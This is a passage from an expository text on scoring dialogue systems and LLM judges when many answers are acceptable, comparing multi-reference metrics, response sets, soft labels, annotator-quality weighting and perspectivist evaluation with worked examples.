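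where *d* is any measure of similarity, such as BLEU. In other words, the system gets credit for its resemblance to the closest reference and loses nothing for differing from the rest. An average would be a poor choice here, because a good reply to the emergency call ("Was anything stolen?") should not lose marks for failing to resemble "I will send someone right away."

In one of their examples, a customer asks for the check. A system replied, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you," and human raters gave it the top mark of 5. Compared with the recorded reply, "ok, how was everything?", it scored only 0.03 on BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and two-word runs. With the new references, which included "i'll be right back with it," the score rose to 0.33.

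To decide who should write the replies, Gupta and colleagues used 100 contexts to compare one worker writing four replies, two workers writing two each, and four workers writing one each. Four separate workers produced the least varied sets because each tended to write the obvious reply, whereas a worker writing several had to think of others, so they had one worker write all four. This was a sensible way to cover more of the possible replies, but the resulting sets reflect only what one person thought of and do not show how common each reply is.

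Workers rated the new replies nearly as highly as the originals. In the check with distractors, they rated 92% of the new replies and 95% of the originals appropriate or very appropriate, and 5% of the new replies and 3% of the originals inappropriate.

The team tested whether extra references brought automatic scores closer to human judgment. They collected five replies to each of 100 contexts, four from different systems and one from a person, and five workers rated each reply. They removed workers whose agreement with the others was very low (kappa under 0.2), which left an average kappa of 0.43, and then correlated the ratings with the automatic scores.

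| Similarity measure | Rank correlation with one reference | With five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.072 | 0.220 |
| METEOR (aligned words) | 0.106 | 0.225 |
| Vector Extrema (word meanings as numbers) | 0.192 | 0.279 |

With one reference response, BLEU-2 had no statistically significant correlation with human ratings. Every measure correlated better with five references, but even the best correlation was weak, so a designer could not rely on any of these measures to judge a single reply.

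The extra references also corrected the ranking of human replies on BLEU-2. Against one reference, human replies scored below those of three of the four systems, all of which were primitive by later standards. Against several references, human replies scored 0.164 and the best system's scored 0.106. One system still scored slightly higher than people on Vector Extrema and on another measure based on word meanings. The human score may be too high or too low, because each human reply was one of the four collected for its context. Most of its references therefore came from the same writer, who had been trying not to repeat themselves.

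Gupta and colleagues found that the correlation with human ratings rose steeply up to three to five references, more slowly to about seven, and leveled off at around eight. They concluded that four to eight references cover the space of replies well enough. That conclusion holds for similarity measures of this kind on polite everyday English. The plateau could also mean the measure can't improve further, even though the references still lack many good replies. The researchers doubted that one number suits every context, since "Would you like to dance?" has fewer possible replies than "What did you do yesterday?", and they suggested collecting more references where replies are likely to vary more.

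A set of references can also measure whether a system knows more than one good reply. The system produces several replies to the same context, and for each reference the scorer finds the most similar one. The average of those similarities over all the references is called *recall*:

recall = (1/M) × the sum, over the M references, of the highest d(yᵢ, rⱼ) among the system's replies yᵢ

Suppose the five good replies to the emergency call are the references and, for simplicity, *d* is 1 when two replies mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. A system that asks when the break-in happened in five different wordings has a recall of 0.2, while one that produces all five replies has a recall of 1. Recall based on BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.205 with workers' ratings of diversity, which counted only appropriate replies. The usual measure of variety, the proportion of two-word runs that are distinct,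 had a correlation of −0.128, because nonsensical replies can also be varied.

### A score relative to other people

When several answers are acceptable, the highest score a person could expect differs from item to item. *QuAC* (2018) introduced a benchmark of conversations in which one person questions another about a text. It accounts for this variation with the *human equivalence score* (HEQ), the share of questions on which a system's F1 is at least as high as an average person's. F1 measures word overlap and falls if an answer omits words in the reference or adds words that are not in it.

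To estimate the human F1 for a question, the scorer sets aside each reference in turn and compares it with the closest of the others. Suppose Ann's and Ben's answers overlap at 0.8, while Cara's overlaps with Ann's at 0.2 and with Ben's at 0.3. The three comparisons give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, an average of 0.63. The system's answer is compared with the same sets of remaining references. If it is identical to Cara's, it scores 1 when Ann's or Ben's answer is set aside and 0.3 when Cara's is, an average of 0.77. The system passes because its average is above the human F1, even though its answer matches only the one that differed from the other two. The human F1 is also lower on questions where people's answers vary, as those who consider several responses acceptable would want.

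The stricter version, HEQ-D, counts a dialogue only if the system passes on every question in it. According to *A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)* (2020), the best single model on the QuAC leaderboard in November 2019 had an F1 of 73.5, compared with 81.1 for people. It passed on 69.8% of questions but on only 12.1% of whole dialogues. Much of that drop is expected, since a system that passes each question 69.8% of the time would pass six independent questions in a row only 12% of the time. Still, users experience whole conversations, and the average over questions doesn't show how rarely the system passed on every question in one.

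*QuAC* does not accept all variation. Its evaluation excludes every question with a human F1 below 40 out of 100, roughly the noisiest tenth of the annotations. A low F1 can mean that someone answered badly or that the question had many good answers with few words in common, and the filter removes both kinds of question.

An *LLM judge*, a language model that rates another system's responses in place of people, can work without references, though a designer can still show it a few as examples of acceptable replies. Unlike BLEU, it can recognize the same meaning in different words. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to check such a judge. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one gold label and measure how often the judge agrees with it. This brings back the assumption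 of a single correct answer, although people now often supply ratings instead of replies.

### Marking every acceptable candidate

Marking all the good replies in a list is easier for annotators than inventing them. In Visual Dialog, a benchmark for conversations about a picture, a system ranks 100 candidate replies to each question, including the one a person originally gave. The benchmark's older score, *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), depends only on where the system ranks that original reply. A question earns 1 if the system ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and MRR is the average over all questions.

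The designers later added "dense annotations," for which several workers judged all 100 candidates. Each candidate's relevance is the share of workers who marked it correct. *Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) scores a ranking against these judgments. It divides the relevance of the candidate in each position *i* by log₂(i + 1), so that lower positions count for less, and sums over the first *K* positions, where *K* is the number of candidates that at least one worker marked correct. It then divides this sum by the highest one possible.

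The two scores can conflict. Suppose the question is whether it is sunny in the picture, and the original speaker answered "I think so." Half the workers marked that answer as correct, all of them accepted "yes" and "yes, it is," and none accepted any other answer. *K* is therefore 3, and the best possible total is 1 + 0.63 + 0.25 = 1.88.

| System's first three candidates | MRR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
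| "I think so," then two wrong replies | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| "Yes," "yes, it is," "I think so" | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The second ranking is better if the goal is to measure whether a system can answer questions about pictures. MRR scores the first higher because it rewards guessing what one person happened to say. In practice, further training on the dense annotations tends to raise a system's NDCG and lower its MRR.

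Chierici and Habash (2021), in *A View From The Crowd*, built a smaller answer key of this kind for a digital avatar. A person recorded 431 video answers in advance, and the system has to pick the best one for each question the user asks. The same person had already marked which recordings suited which questions. By that key, the best system found few of the right answers, yet it held a conversation reasonably well, and the researchers wondered whether the key was too narrow.

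The researchers pooled the ten best recordings from each of five retrieval methods, which gave about 24 candidates per question. Mechanical Turk workers saw three turns of the conversation followed by a candidate, and rated the match from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each candidate, which entered the crowd's key if its average rating was at least 3.5. The results for the best system on the development dialogues, which the researchers used to compare methods, were as follows.

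| Score | Avatar maker's key | Crowd's key |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1: share of all acceptable answers that the first choice covers | 24.0% | 7.5% |
| Success Rate@1: share of questions with an acceptable first choice | 33.2% | 42.3% |
| Success Rate@10: share with an acceptable answer among the first ten | 66.8% | 82.4% |

The system chose the same recordings in both columns. Recall fell when the key accepted more answers, because a single choice covers a smaller part of a larger set. Success Rate rose because more answers counted as right. An avatar can play only one recording at a time, so Chierici and Habash recommend Success Rate@1. On a separate set of test dialogues, this measure rose from 11.9% with the maker's key to 25.2% with the crowd's.

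Some of that increase corrects real omissions, since the avatar maker would have had to consider 284,029 pairs of questions and answers and seems to have missed some good ones. Other parts are more doubtful. In one conversation, the avatar maker had answered "No" when asked whether some new information changed an earlier opinion, and the system chose "Kind of." An annotator who has read three turns may well find both replies natural without knowing which one is true of the speaker. Chierici and Habash acknowledge that yes/no questions often have this problem.

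The researchers' screening of workers is also hard to reconcile with their aim of building a key with several acceptable answers. Every worker had to rate the avatar maker's actual reply, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who gave it less than 4, which removed about 36% of the data. Before this screening, the actual replies averaged only 3.96 in the development dialogues and 3.76 in the test dialogues. Some of the excluded workers were surely careless, but others may have honestly thought that the actual reply was a poor fit.

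### Forced choice and response sets

A forced choice, such as the one Circa's workers faced, records what an annotator picked and loses what else they would have accepted.

In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why an item may have several correct responses. Its instructions may be ambiguous, giving too little information to settle on one interpretation, or they may be vague about where to draw a line. One of their items asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might recognize an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader might think of a slur from the Second World War. An item's *valid response set* contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, so here it contains both yes and no.

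A system's true performance is then the probability that its response falls anywhere in the valid response set. The usual score is the probability that it matches the single gold label. If the gold labels are valid, this score is often lower than true performance and never higher. In experiments with simulated data, the gap grew with the share of items that had more than one correct response.

Working out the full set of acceptable responses for every item may cost too much, so the 2024 paper also proposes estimating a range for the true score. Suppose a system matches the gold label on 70 of 100 items, and a check of a random sample suggests that 20 of the 100 have more than one correct response. Ignoring annotator errors, at most 20 of the 30 apparent mistakes could be valid responses, so the true score is between 70% and 90%. If the designer knows which 20 items are affected and the system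 missed 8 of them, the range narrows to between 70% and 78%. One way to find the affected items is to sort all the items by how much annotators agree, though this would not reveal a misreading that every annotator shared.

The 2025 paper goes back to the annotators. A *response set* here is all the options that one annotator considers reasonable, and different annotators can have different response sets for the same item. The link between what people think and what a forced choice records is

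O = Fθ

where θ (theta) is a list of the shares of annotators who hold each response set, F is a table of how often people with each response set pick each option when they have to choose, and O is the resulting share of answers for each option. The full model has another table for errors, which this simpler version leaves out.

Take a yes/no question on which 30% of people would accept only yes, 30% only no, and 40% either. Those who would accept either pick no three times in four, perhaps because it feels safer. The calculation is

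share answering yes = (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.3) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.40

and 60% answer no, which becomes the gold label. Now give the question repeatedly to an LLM judge with exactly the same readings, accepting only yes 30% of the time, only no 30%, and either 40%. The judge has the opposite habit and picks yes three times in four when it would accept either, so it answers yes 60% of the time. A second judge never considers both answers reasonable. It accepts only yes 40% of the time and only no 60%.

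| | Answers yes when forced to choose | Accepts yes | Accepts no |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| First judge | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Second judge | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The first judge's response sets match people's exactly, while the second judge's miss every case in which both answers are reasonable. Yet the forced choices make the second judge look perfect and the first look biased toward yes. More annotators would not help, because very different combinations of F and θ can produce the same O. Soft labels, which store the share of annotators choosing each option, lose this information for the same reason if they come from a forced choice.

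Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. Judges selected by the standard method, agreement with forced-choice ratings, performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the average loss was presumably smaller. In one example from the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

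Most existing datasets contain only forced choices. The software can reconstruct response sets from them by assuming how often a person who picked one option would also have accepted another, so the size of the loss depends partly on that assumption. The repository recommends replacing the assumption with data where possible. By its estimate, about 100 items answered in both formats are enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well. The tasks also concern properties such as toxicity, factuality and relevance, so the 31% is weak evidence of how much a benchmark of next turns would gain. The mechanism should still carry over to dialogue, since it only requires that some people find two options reasonable and have to pick one.

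In the dinner booking example, each of the ten workers might have rejected the two options they did not choose. Or all ten might have thought that asking again was reasonable, though seven preferred something else. In the second case, "ask again" is the only response that everyone accepts, yet the gold label counts it as wrong. The ten recorded answers are the same in both cases, but a designer could find out which is true by letting workers tick every next step they find acceptable.

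That question may even be easier to answer. The repository suggests that response sets can reduce the effort for simple questions, because people no longer have to choose between two reasonable options, but may increase it when the list is long. Nobody has yet measured this trade-off properly. A worker using Circa's eight labels would have to consider each one for every exchange, which might take much longer than 23 seconds.

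Designers who want a single gold label can add context until only one answer is right. This is sometimes a good idea, but like discarding ambiguous items, it can remove what a benchmark is meant to test. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar point about safety, where many people regard judgments as inherently subjective and a benchmark without ambiguous items would omit much of what it needs to cover.

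### Omissions, cutoffs and safe replies

A written set of replies is never complete, so a good reply that resembles none of them still scores lower. When annotators choose from a list of candidates instead, they can accept only the replies they are shown. Chierici and Habash's workers never saw most of the 431 recordings for any given question. A system's reply that matches none of the accepted ones may be bad or merely missing from the set, and only a person or a judge who reads it can tell which.

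Where annotators do choose from a complete list, the designer must decide how much support an answer needs. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) describes a rule from visual question answering that avoids a sharp cutoff. An answer that at least three annotators gave receives full credit, and an answer that fewer gave receives a third of a point per annotator. The scores below apply this rule and three simple cutoffs to the dinner item, and include a third system, Z, which always asks again.

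| Rule | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any answer that one worker gave | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accept answers that two or more gave | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Accept answers that four or more gave | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Full credit for three, a third of a point for each worker below that | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.0 |

The workers' answers don't determine which row is right. Setting the cutoff one above the number of workers who chose "ask again" drops Z from a perfect score to zero. A fixed cutoff also becomes more lenient as the number of workers grows. If 100 workers split in the same proportions as these ten, about ten would add the user to the booking, and a cutoff of two would accept that action even though nine in ten workers did not choose it.

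A cutoff based on a share of annotators avoids that problem. In the 2025 framework, the designer sets a threshold τ (tau), and an option counts as acceptable if more than that proportion of annotators include it in their response sets. In the yes/no example above, 70% of people accept "yes", so it passes a threshold of one half, although only 40% picked it under forced choice. The threshold is explicit, and a designer can set it according to how serious mistakes would be. A company that wants to catch nearly all toxic messages might act when 20% of annotators consider "toxic" a reasonable label. But two careful designers could choose different thresholds and rank the same systems differently.

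Averaging ratings hides the same kind of decision. Chierici and Habash's rule includes a reply rated 5, 5 and 1 (average 3.67) in the key, although one worker thought it clearly did not fit, and excludes a reply rated 4, 3 and 3 (average 3.33), although nobody disliked it. Such cases are probably not rare in their data, because two randomly chosen ratings of the same reply agreed barely more often than chance would predict (weighted kappa of 0.10 in the development dialogues and 0.04 in the test dialogues).

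Answer keys that accept many replies also favor safe ones. Gupta and colleagues note that extra references tend to raise every system's score, including the scores of dull replies, and Chierici and Habash found that "sure" and "OK" suited a great many questions. In the dinner assistant example, System Z gives a safe reply by asking again. It scores as well as X under the two-worker rule, and it would probably do well on any item where a user hints at something, since asking again is seldom outrageous, but users would soon tire of explaining every hint. Measuring recall does not solve the problem, because it rewards a system for producing all the acceptable replies, regardless of how often people use each one. Six workers wanted the assistant to take the hint and three wanted it to ask, but a key that simply accepts both answers does not record how many workers chose each.

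## The view that the spread of answers is itself the target

A *soft label* records the share of annotators who gave each answer, which a list of acceptable answers omits. For the dinner booking, the soft label is 60% "leave the user off," 30% "ask again" and 10% "add the user." A system does well if its answers have the same spread. By this measure System Y is perfect, and System X is overconfident because it leaves the user off every time.

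Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue for this view with examples from medical text. Crowd workers read a sentence and marked the relation it expressed between two highlighted terms. Every worker chose "treats" for the sentence "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus." They split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence that said antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War and DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. That sentence implies that antibiotics have some effect against typhus but doesn't state it. Gold labels would make the two sentences look equally clear. The split showed that the second was a poor example of either relation, and Aroyo and Welty would give it less weight in training and testing.

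They accept that detailed guidelines produce more agreement, but call this "perfuming the agreement scores." One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington when they read a sentence about her getting away from it.

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, reply directly to Bowman and Dahl, who would discard disputed items before release. Basile and colleagues think this raises scores by hiding the difficult part of the task. They also find it inconsistent that researchers who test translation or conversation have long accepted that several outputs can be good, while those who test how a system interprets a sentence still assume one correct reading. Circa combines both approaches, because ten people could answer a question in ten different ways, but each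 answer was then given a single meaning.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the position its current name. *Human label variation* is plausible variation in annotation, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views cannot all hold. One of the paper's examples resembles the exchanges in Circa. One person asks, "Hey. Everything ok?" and another replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." The reply could mean no, or yes with a complaint. If both readings are plausible, a system that understands people should predict that they will interpret the reply differently, and roughly how they will divide. The debate continues. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed six years of papers from seven conferences, and they blame a "positivistic fallacy" for the habit of treating human disagreement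 as technical noise.

### Comparing two spreads

A scoring rule for soft labels measures the distance between the workers' shares, *p*, and the system's, *q*. The simplest is *total variation*:

TV = ½ × the sum over all options of |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For System X this is half of (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.4, so X would have to change 40% of its answers to match the workers. For System Y it is 0.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each spread with *m*, the average of the two:

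JS = ½ × the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ × the sum of qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The average of X's spread and the workers' spread is 80%, 15% and 5%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.16. Researchers often report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.40 here.

*Cross-entropy* is the negative of the sum of pᵢ log qᵢ, and it penalizes overconfidence much more severely. X gives no probability to two answers that some workers chose, so its cross-entropy is infinite. Y scores 0.90, the best possible result for this item, whereas the best possible result on an item with unanimous workers is 0. Average cross-entropy therefore depends partly on how much workers disagree on the items, which makes it awkward to compare across benchmarks.

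None of these measures takes account of the order of the options. If people rate something from 1 to 6, a system that is wrong by one step should be penalized less than a system that is wrong by five. *Wasserstein distance* does this by calculating the smallest average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an item in which Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi." Four people rated the reply's sarcasm as 1, 1, 2 and 3. The Wasserstein distance is 2.25 for a system certain that the answer is 4, and 4.25 for one certain that it is 6. Total variation is 1 in both cases, because no rater chose 4 or 6.

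Another way to compare systems is to measure how often each gives the same answer as a randomly chosen worker. This rate is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ.

| Dinner booking | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | infinite | 0.90 |
| Agreement with a random worker (higher is better) | 60% | 46% |

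Y scores lower than X in the last row because it sometimes gives answers that few workers chose. No system can exceed X's 60%, because always giving the most popular answer maximizes agreement with a randomly chosen person. Matching the spread of answers and agreeing with people are therefore different goals, and a designer should choose a measure that fits the intended one.

### Unclear items and careless workers

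A spread of answers contains careless ones too. Dawid–Skene attributes all disagreement to annotators' errors, but *CrowdTruth*, the method that Aroyo and Welty proposed, also allows for unclear items and badly chosen labels. In Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues' *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), each of these has a quality score between 0 and 1:

- An item's quality is the average agreement between pairs of workers who labeled it.
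- A worker's quality is their average agreement with other individual workers, multiplied by their agreement with the others' combined answers.
- A label's quality is the probability that when one worker picks it, another worker does too.

Each score is an average weighted by the other scores. All of them start at 1, and the program recalculates them in turn until they stop changing.

The weighting distinguishes an unclear item from a poor worker. When each worker picks a single option, two workers agree either completely or not at all. On the dinner item, 18 of the 45 pairs agree, so its quality starts at 0.4. Suppose the same ten workers label an easier item, where the user says "No, please leave me off." Nine choose to leave the user off and one adds the user, so 36 pairs agree and the quality is 0.8.

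Dana chose "ask again" on the dinner item, which two of the nine other workers also chose, and joined the majority on the easy one, where she agreed with eight of the nine. The simple average of her agreement is 0.56. Weighted by item quality, it is

(0.4 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.89) / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.67

Eli did the opposite. He sided with the majority on the dinner item and was the only one to add the user on the easy item. His simple average is 0.28, and weighting lowers it to 0.19. An unpopular answer lowers a worker's score much more on a clear item than on an unclear one. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the same effect with 20 workers, where disagreeing with the other 19 greatly lowers a worker's score, but an even split mainly lowers the item's score.

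CrowdTruth's final output resembles a soft label in which workers with higher quality scores count for more. If the one worker who would add the user to the dinner booking had a score of 0.2 and the others each had 0.8, the shares would move from 60, 30 and 10% to about 65, 32 and 3%.

Label scores help find problems in the list of options. In Aroyo and Welty's medical data, neither experts nor other workers could reliably tell "causes" from "side effect" in actual sentences, although the two relations have distinct definitions. In another set of sentences, the most common choice was "other," which meant that the list didn't suit the text. Circa's relaxed labels were a manual fix for a similar problem.

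Aroyo and Welty report that an earlier version of the worker scores was more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. But CrowdTruth still infers quality from agreement, so it can still underweight a sensible minority. In the earlier case of 200 items and ten annotators, three annotators always ask again when the user hints. The CrowdTruth formulas give each of those three a little over half the weight of each of the other seven, and the share for "ask again" on the hints falls from 30% to about 19%. This is better than Dawid–Skene's result, but it still understates how many people would ask.

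### Whether a second crowd gives the same spread

A soft label is a sensible target only if the spread of answers would look much the same with other annotators. The two best-known studies of this test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rather than dialogue. Working out what "I have an early start tomorrow" implies takes a similar skill, but choosing an assistant's next action also involves judging what an assistant ought to do, and these studies did not ask annotators to make that judgment.

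Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

For each pair, the study set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the others. One was a single bell curve, which is what one true answer plus random error would produce, and the other allowed several peaks. The extra peaks generally helped to predict the ten ratings set aside, which they should not have done if they came from chance. In about 20% of pairs, a second peak accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Most of the rest had a single peak, so the study also supports using one answer for the majority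 of items.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then tested whether people disagree because a lone sentence leaves too much out. They collected ratings for pairs of words, for the same words in sentences, and for the sentences in full paragraphs. Disagreement rose as context was added, with an average variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Shown only the words, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled picnicking out and a smaller group thought it left the matter open. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could raise the variance by itself, and the tendency of ratings to form separate peaks increased between words and sentences but not between sentences and paragraphs. Even so, designers who plan to add context until only one answer is right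 should check that it works.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets and called the result ChaosNLI. For two of the datasets, SNLI and MNLI, they took only items on which three of the original five annotators had agreed. They then gave 200 items from each dataset to 100 new workers.

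| Source of the items | Items | Majority answer changed | Jensen–Shannon distance between the two crowds | Distance for the best model of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (image captions) | 1,514 | 25% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| MNLI (varied texts) | 1,599 | 32% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| αNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 1,532 | 11% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The second crowd very nearly reproduced the first crowd's spread of answers, but the models of 2020 did not. On the MNLI items, all of them did slightly worse than giving the three labels equal probability. ChaosNLI is still used, for instance in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with ambiguous labels.

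Workers split evenly on some items. In one, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Exactly half of the workers thought the second sentence followed from the first, and half thought it might or might not be true. On other items, the original annotators were unrepresentative. Three of five had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but only 7 of the 100 new workers agreed.

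Those seven dissenters out of 100 may not reflect any real difference of opinion. Nie and colleagues could not use agreement to screen workers, because they wanted to study disagreement, so they first found items on which more than 95% of people gave the same answer. Workers had to pass a test made of these items, which about 40% failed for SNLI and MNLI, and later met more of them hidden among the real items. Those who stayed got about 92% of the hidden items right. If about one answer in twelve was a slip, slips could account for all seven dissenters, though not for the even split over the parachute.

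A stable spread of answers may still include bad ones. A second crowd recruited in the same way would probably repeat a common misreading as often as a reasonable interpretation, and would make careless errors at about the same rate. The two studies show that chance does not explain most of the splits, but they don't establish that every answer in them is legitimate.

### Split votes in dialogue datasets

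*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is a set of 58,137 conversations for teaching chatbots to respond to troubling remarks, such as "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone." The language model GPT-3 generated the remarks, and crowd workers wrote constructive replies. Three workers then judged whether GPT-3's side of each conversation was casual, needed caution, or needed human intervention, such as a call to the emergency services.

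Kim and colleagues named each label according to how the workers' votes split. *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning* (2024), which borrows the scheme, explains that if nobody votes for intervention, one vote for caution makes the label "possibly needs caution," two make it "probably needs caution," and three make it "needs caution." The labels are easy to use because an ordinary classifier can learn them without a special scoring rule, but they are coarse. If exactly half of all people would want caution, three workers would produce "possibly" or "probably" three times in eight each, and "casual" or "needs caution" once in eight each. "Possibly" also sounds like a mild worry, although it may come from one person who was very worried. Kim and colleagues released the individual votes with a one-sentence reason for each, so other researchers can use those instead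 of the combined labels.

Learning With Disagreements, a series of competitions that began in 2021, is a fuller test of soft labels. For the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues provided four datasets that included every annotator's answers, and 15 teams submitted predictions for new items. Each item in the two largest datasets pairs a reply with what came before it, so these datasets are close to dialogue.

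The organizers scored predictions in two ways, and lower is better for both. The soft score measured how far a system's predicted spread of answers was from the actual spread, using Wasserstein distance for rating scales and Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, for other answer types. For the individual score, a system predicted each annotator's answer and was scored on the share it got wrong or, on rating scales, how far off it was. The baseline always gave the most common spread or answer in the training data.

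| Dataset and question | Items | Soft score: best (baseline) | Individual score: best (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus: how sarcastic is the reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| MultiPICo: is this reply to a social media post ironic? | 18,778 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Paraphrases: do two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
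| VariErr NLI: does one text follow from another? | 500 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

On irony, the best system predicted the share of annotators who would call a reply ironic with an average error of about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline. The gain is small, although some of the error is unavoidable with about five annotators per item. On sarcasm, the best system was off by about three-quarters of a step on the six-point scale.

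The gains were much larger on the two small datasets, where the same four people labeled everything and wrote explanations that all three leading systems used. Few crowdsourced benchmarks have such a small and steady group of annotators. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well a system would predict the answers of new annotators.

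The top three systems all predicted individual annotators' answers and combined those predictions into soft labels. Opt-ICL, the overall winner under both kinds of scoring, is a language model that its developers first trained on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement. To predict an annotator's answer, they gave it as many of that person's earlier answers as possible. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second with the system described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave their language models ten examples per annotator. Opt-ICL's developers found that including an annotator's earlier answers produced large gains, while demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. However, another team improved a smaller model by adding nationality and ethnicity.

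### Errors, single replies and popular mistakes

Critics object that a soft label mixes errors with opinions, and Plank concedes that separating the two is an open problem. We can't tell from ten votes on the dinner booking whether the person who would add the user had a reason or clicked the wrong button. If 8% of answers are slips, a system that always gives the right answer has a total variation of 0.08 even on perfectly clear items, and could improve its score only by imitating the slips. Hidden test items and CrowdTruth's weights reduce the problem, and collecting annotators' reasons helps more. In VariErr NLI, for example, the annotators later judged whether each label and explanation was valid. A gold label has a similar fault, since it discards minority opinions along with minority errors.

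Another objection is that a deployed assistant must give one reply, and it shouldn't decide whether to book a table by sampling from the spread of answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski answer that a system should pass on its uncertainty, so that the components that use its output can decide how to handle inferences people disagree about. An assistant that estimates that 60% of people would leave the user off might ask again, whereas at 98% it could act at once, even though the gold label is the same in both cases.

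This is a good answer, but it changes what a benchmark should measure. It supports scoring a system's estimate of how people would divide over a remark, but not running the assistant a hundred times and rewarding it for behaving in as many ways as the crowd did. The assistant's action needs a separate score, which might be based on a policy or a set of acceptable responses.

An answer also isn't right just because many people choose it. Most workers mistook the recording of an electric beater for a drill, so a soft label would reward a system for saying "drill" 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues say that the wisdom of the crowd behind their own safety labels is not equivalent to moral correctness, and that the labels may favor majority opinions at the expense of marginalized groups.

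Aroyo and Welty take the radical position that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. They suggest that annotators asked to find terrorists in a sentence about Osama bin Laden's support for fighters in Afghanistan would have labeled him a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. They count both labels as valid for their time and recommend collecting annotations continuously.

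Benchmark designers can use soft labels without going that far. A soft label records how certain people answered at a certain time, and for some questions that is what the designer needs. In Circa, the share of ordinary speakers who take a reply as a refusal is direct evidence of how the person who asked would take it. But the share of people who choose an answer is weak evidence of what made a noise in a recording, or whether a company's rules allow a refund.

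Even when treated as a survey, a soft label doesn't record who gave which answer. Across a hundred hints like the one about an early start, the key would store 30% for "ask again" whether the same three workers chose it every time or a different three chose it each time. The first pattern would suggest that some people want a more cautious assistant, and the second that everyone is sometimes unsure.

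## The view that answers should be kept separate by person or group

Suppose the ten workers who answered the dinner item belong to two groups of five. Everyone in group A would leave the user off the booking. In group B, one would leave the user off, three would ask again and one would add the user. The soft label for all ten is still 60%, 30% and 10%, but neither group's answers have that distribution. System Y, which matches the soft label exactly, has a total variation distance of 0.4 from each group's distribution.

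*Perspectivism* is the view that a benchmark should record who gave each answer and score systems against each person's or group's answers separately. The main argument for it is that a majority vote can overrule the same small group on every item, and a soft label does not record who gave the minority answers.

The scores below use each group's majority answer as the answer key for that group. They include two more systems. One chooses with equal probability between leaving the user off and asking again. The other is given the user's group and does what most of that group wants.

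| System | Group A (leave off) | Group B (ask again) | Average | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, always leaves off | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Y, copies the pooled spread | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Adapts to the user's group | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

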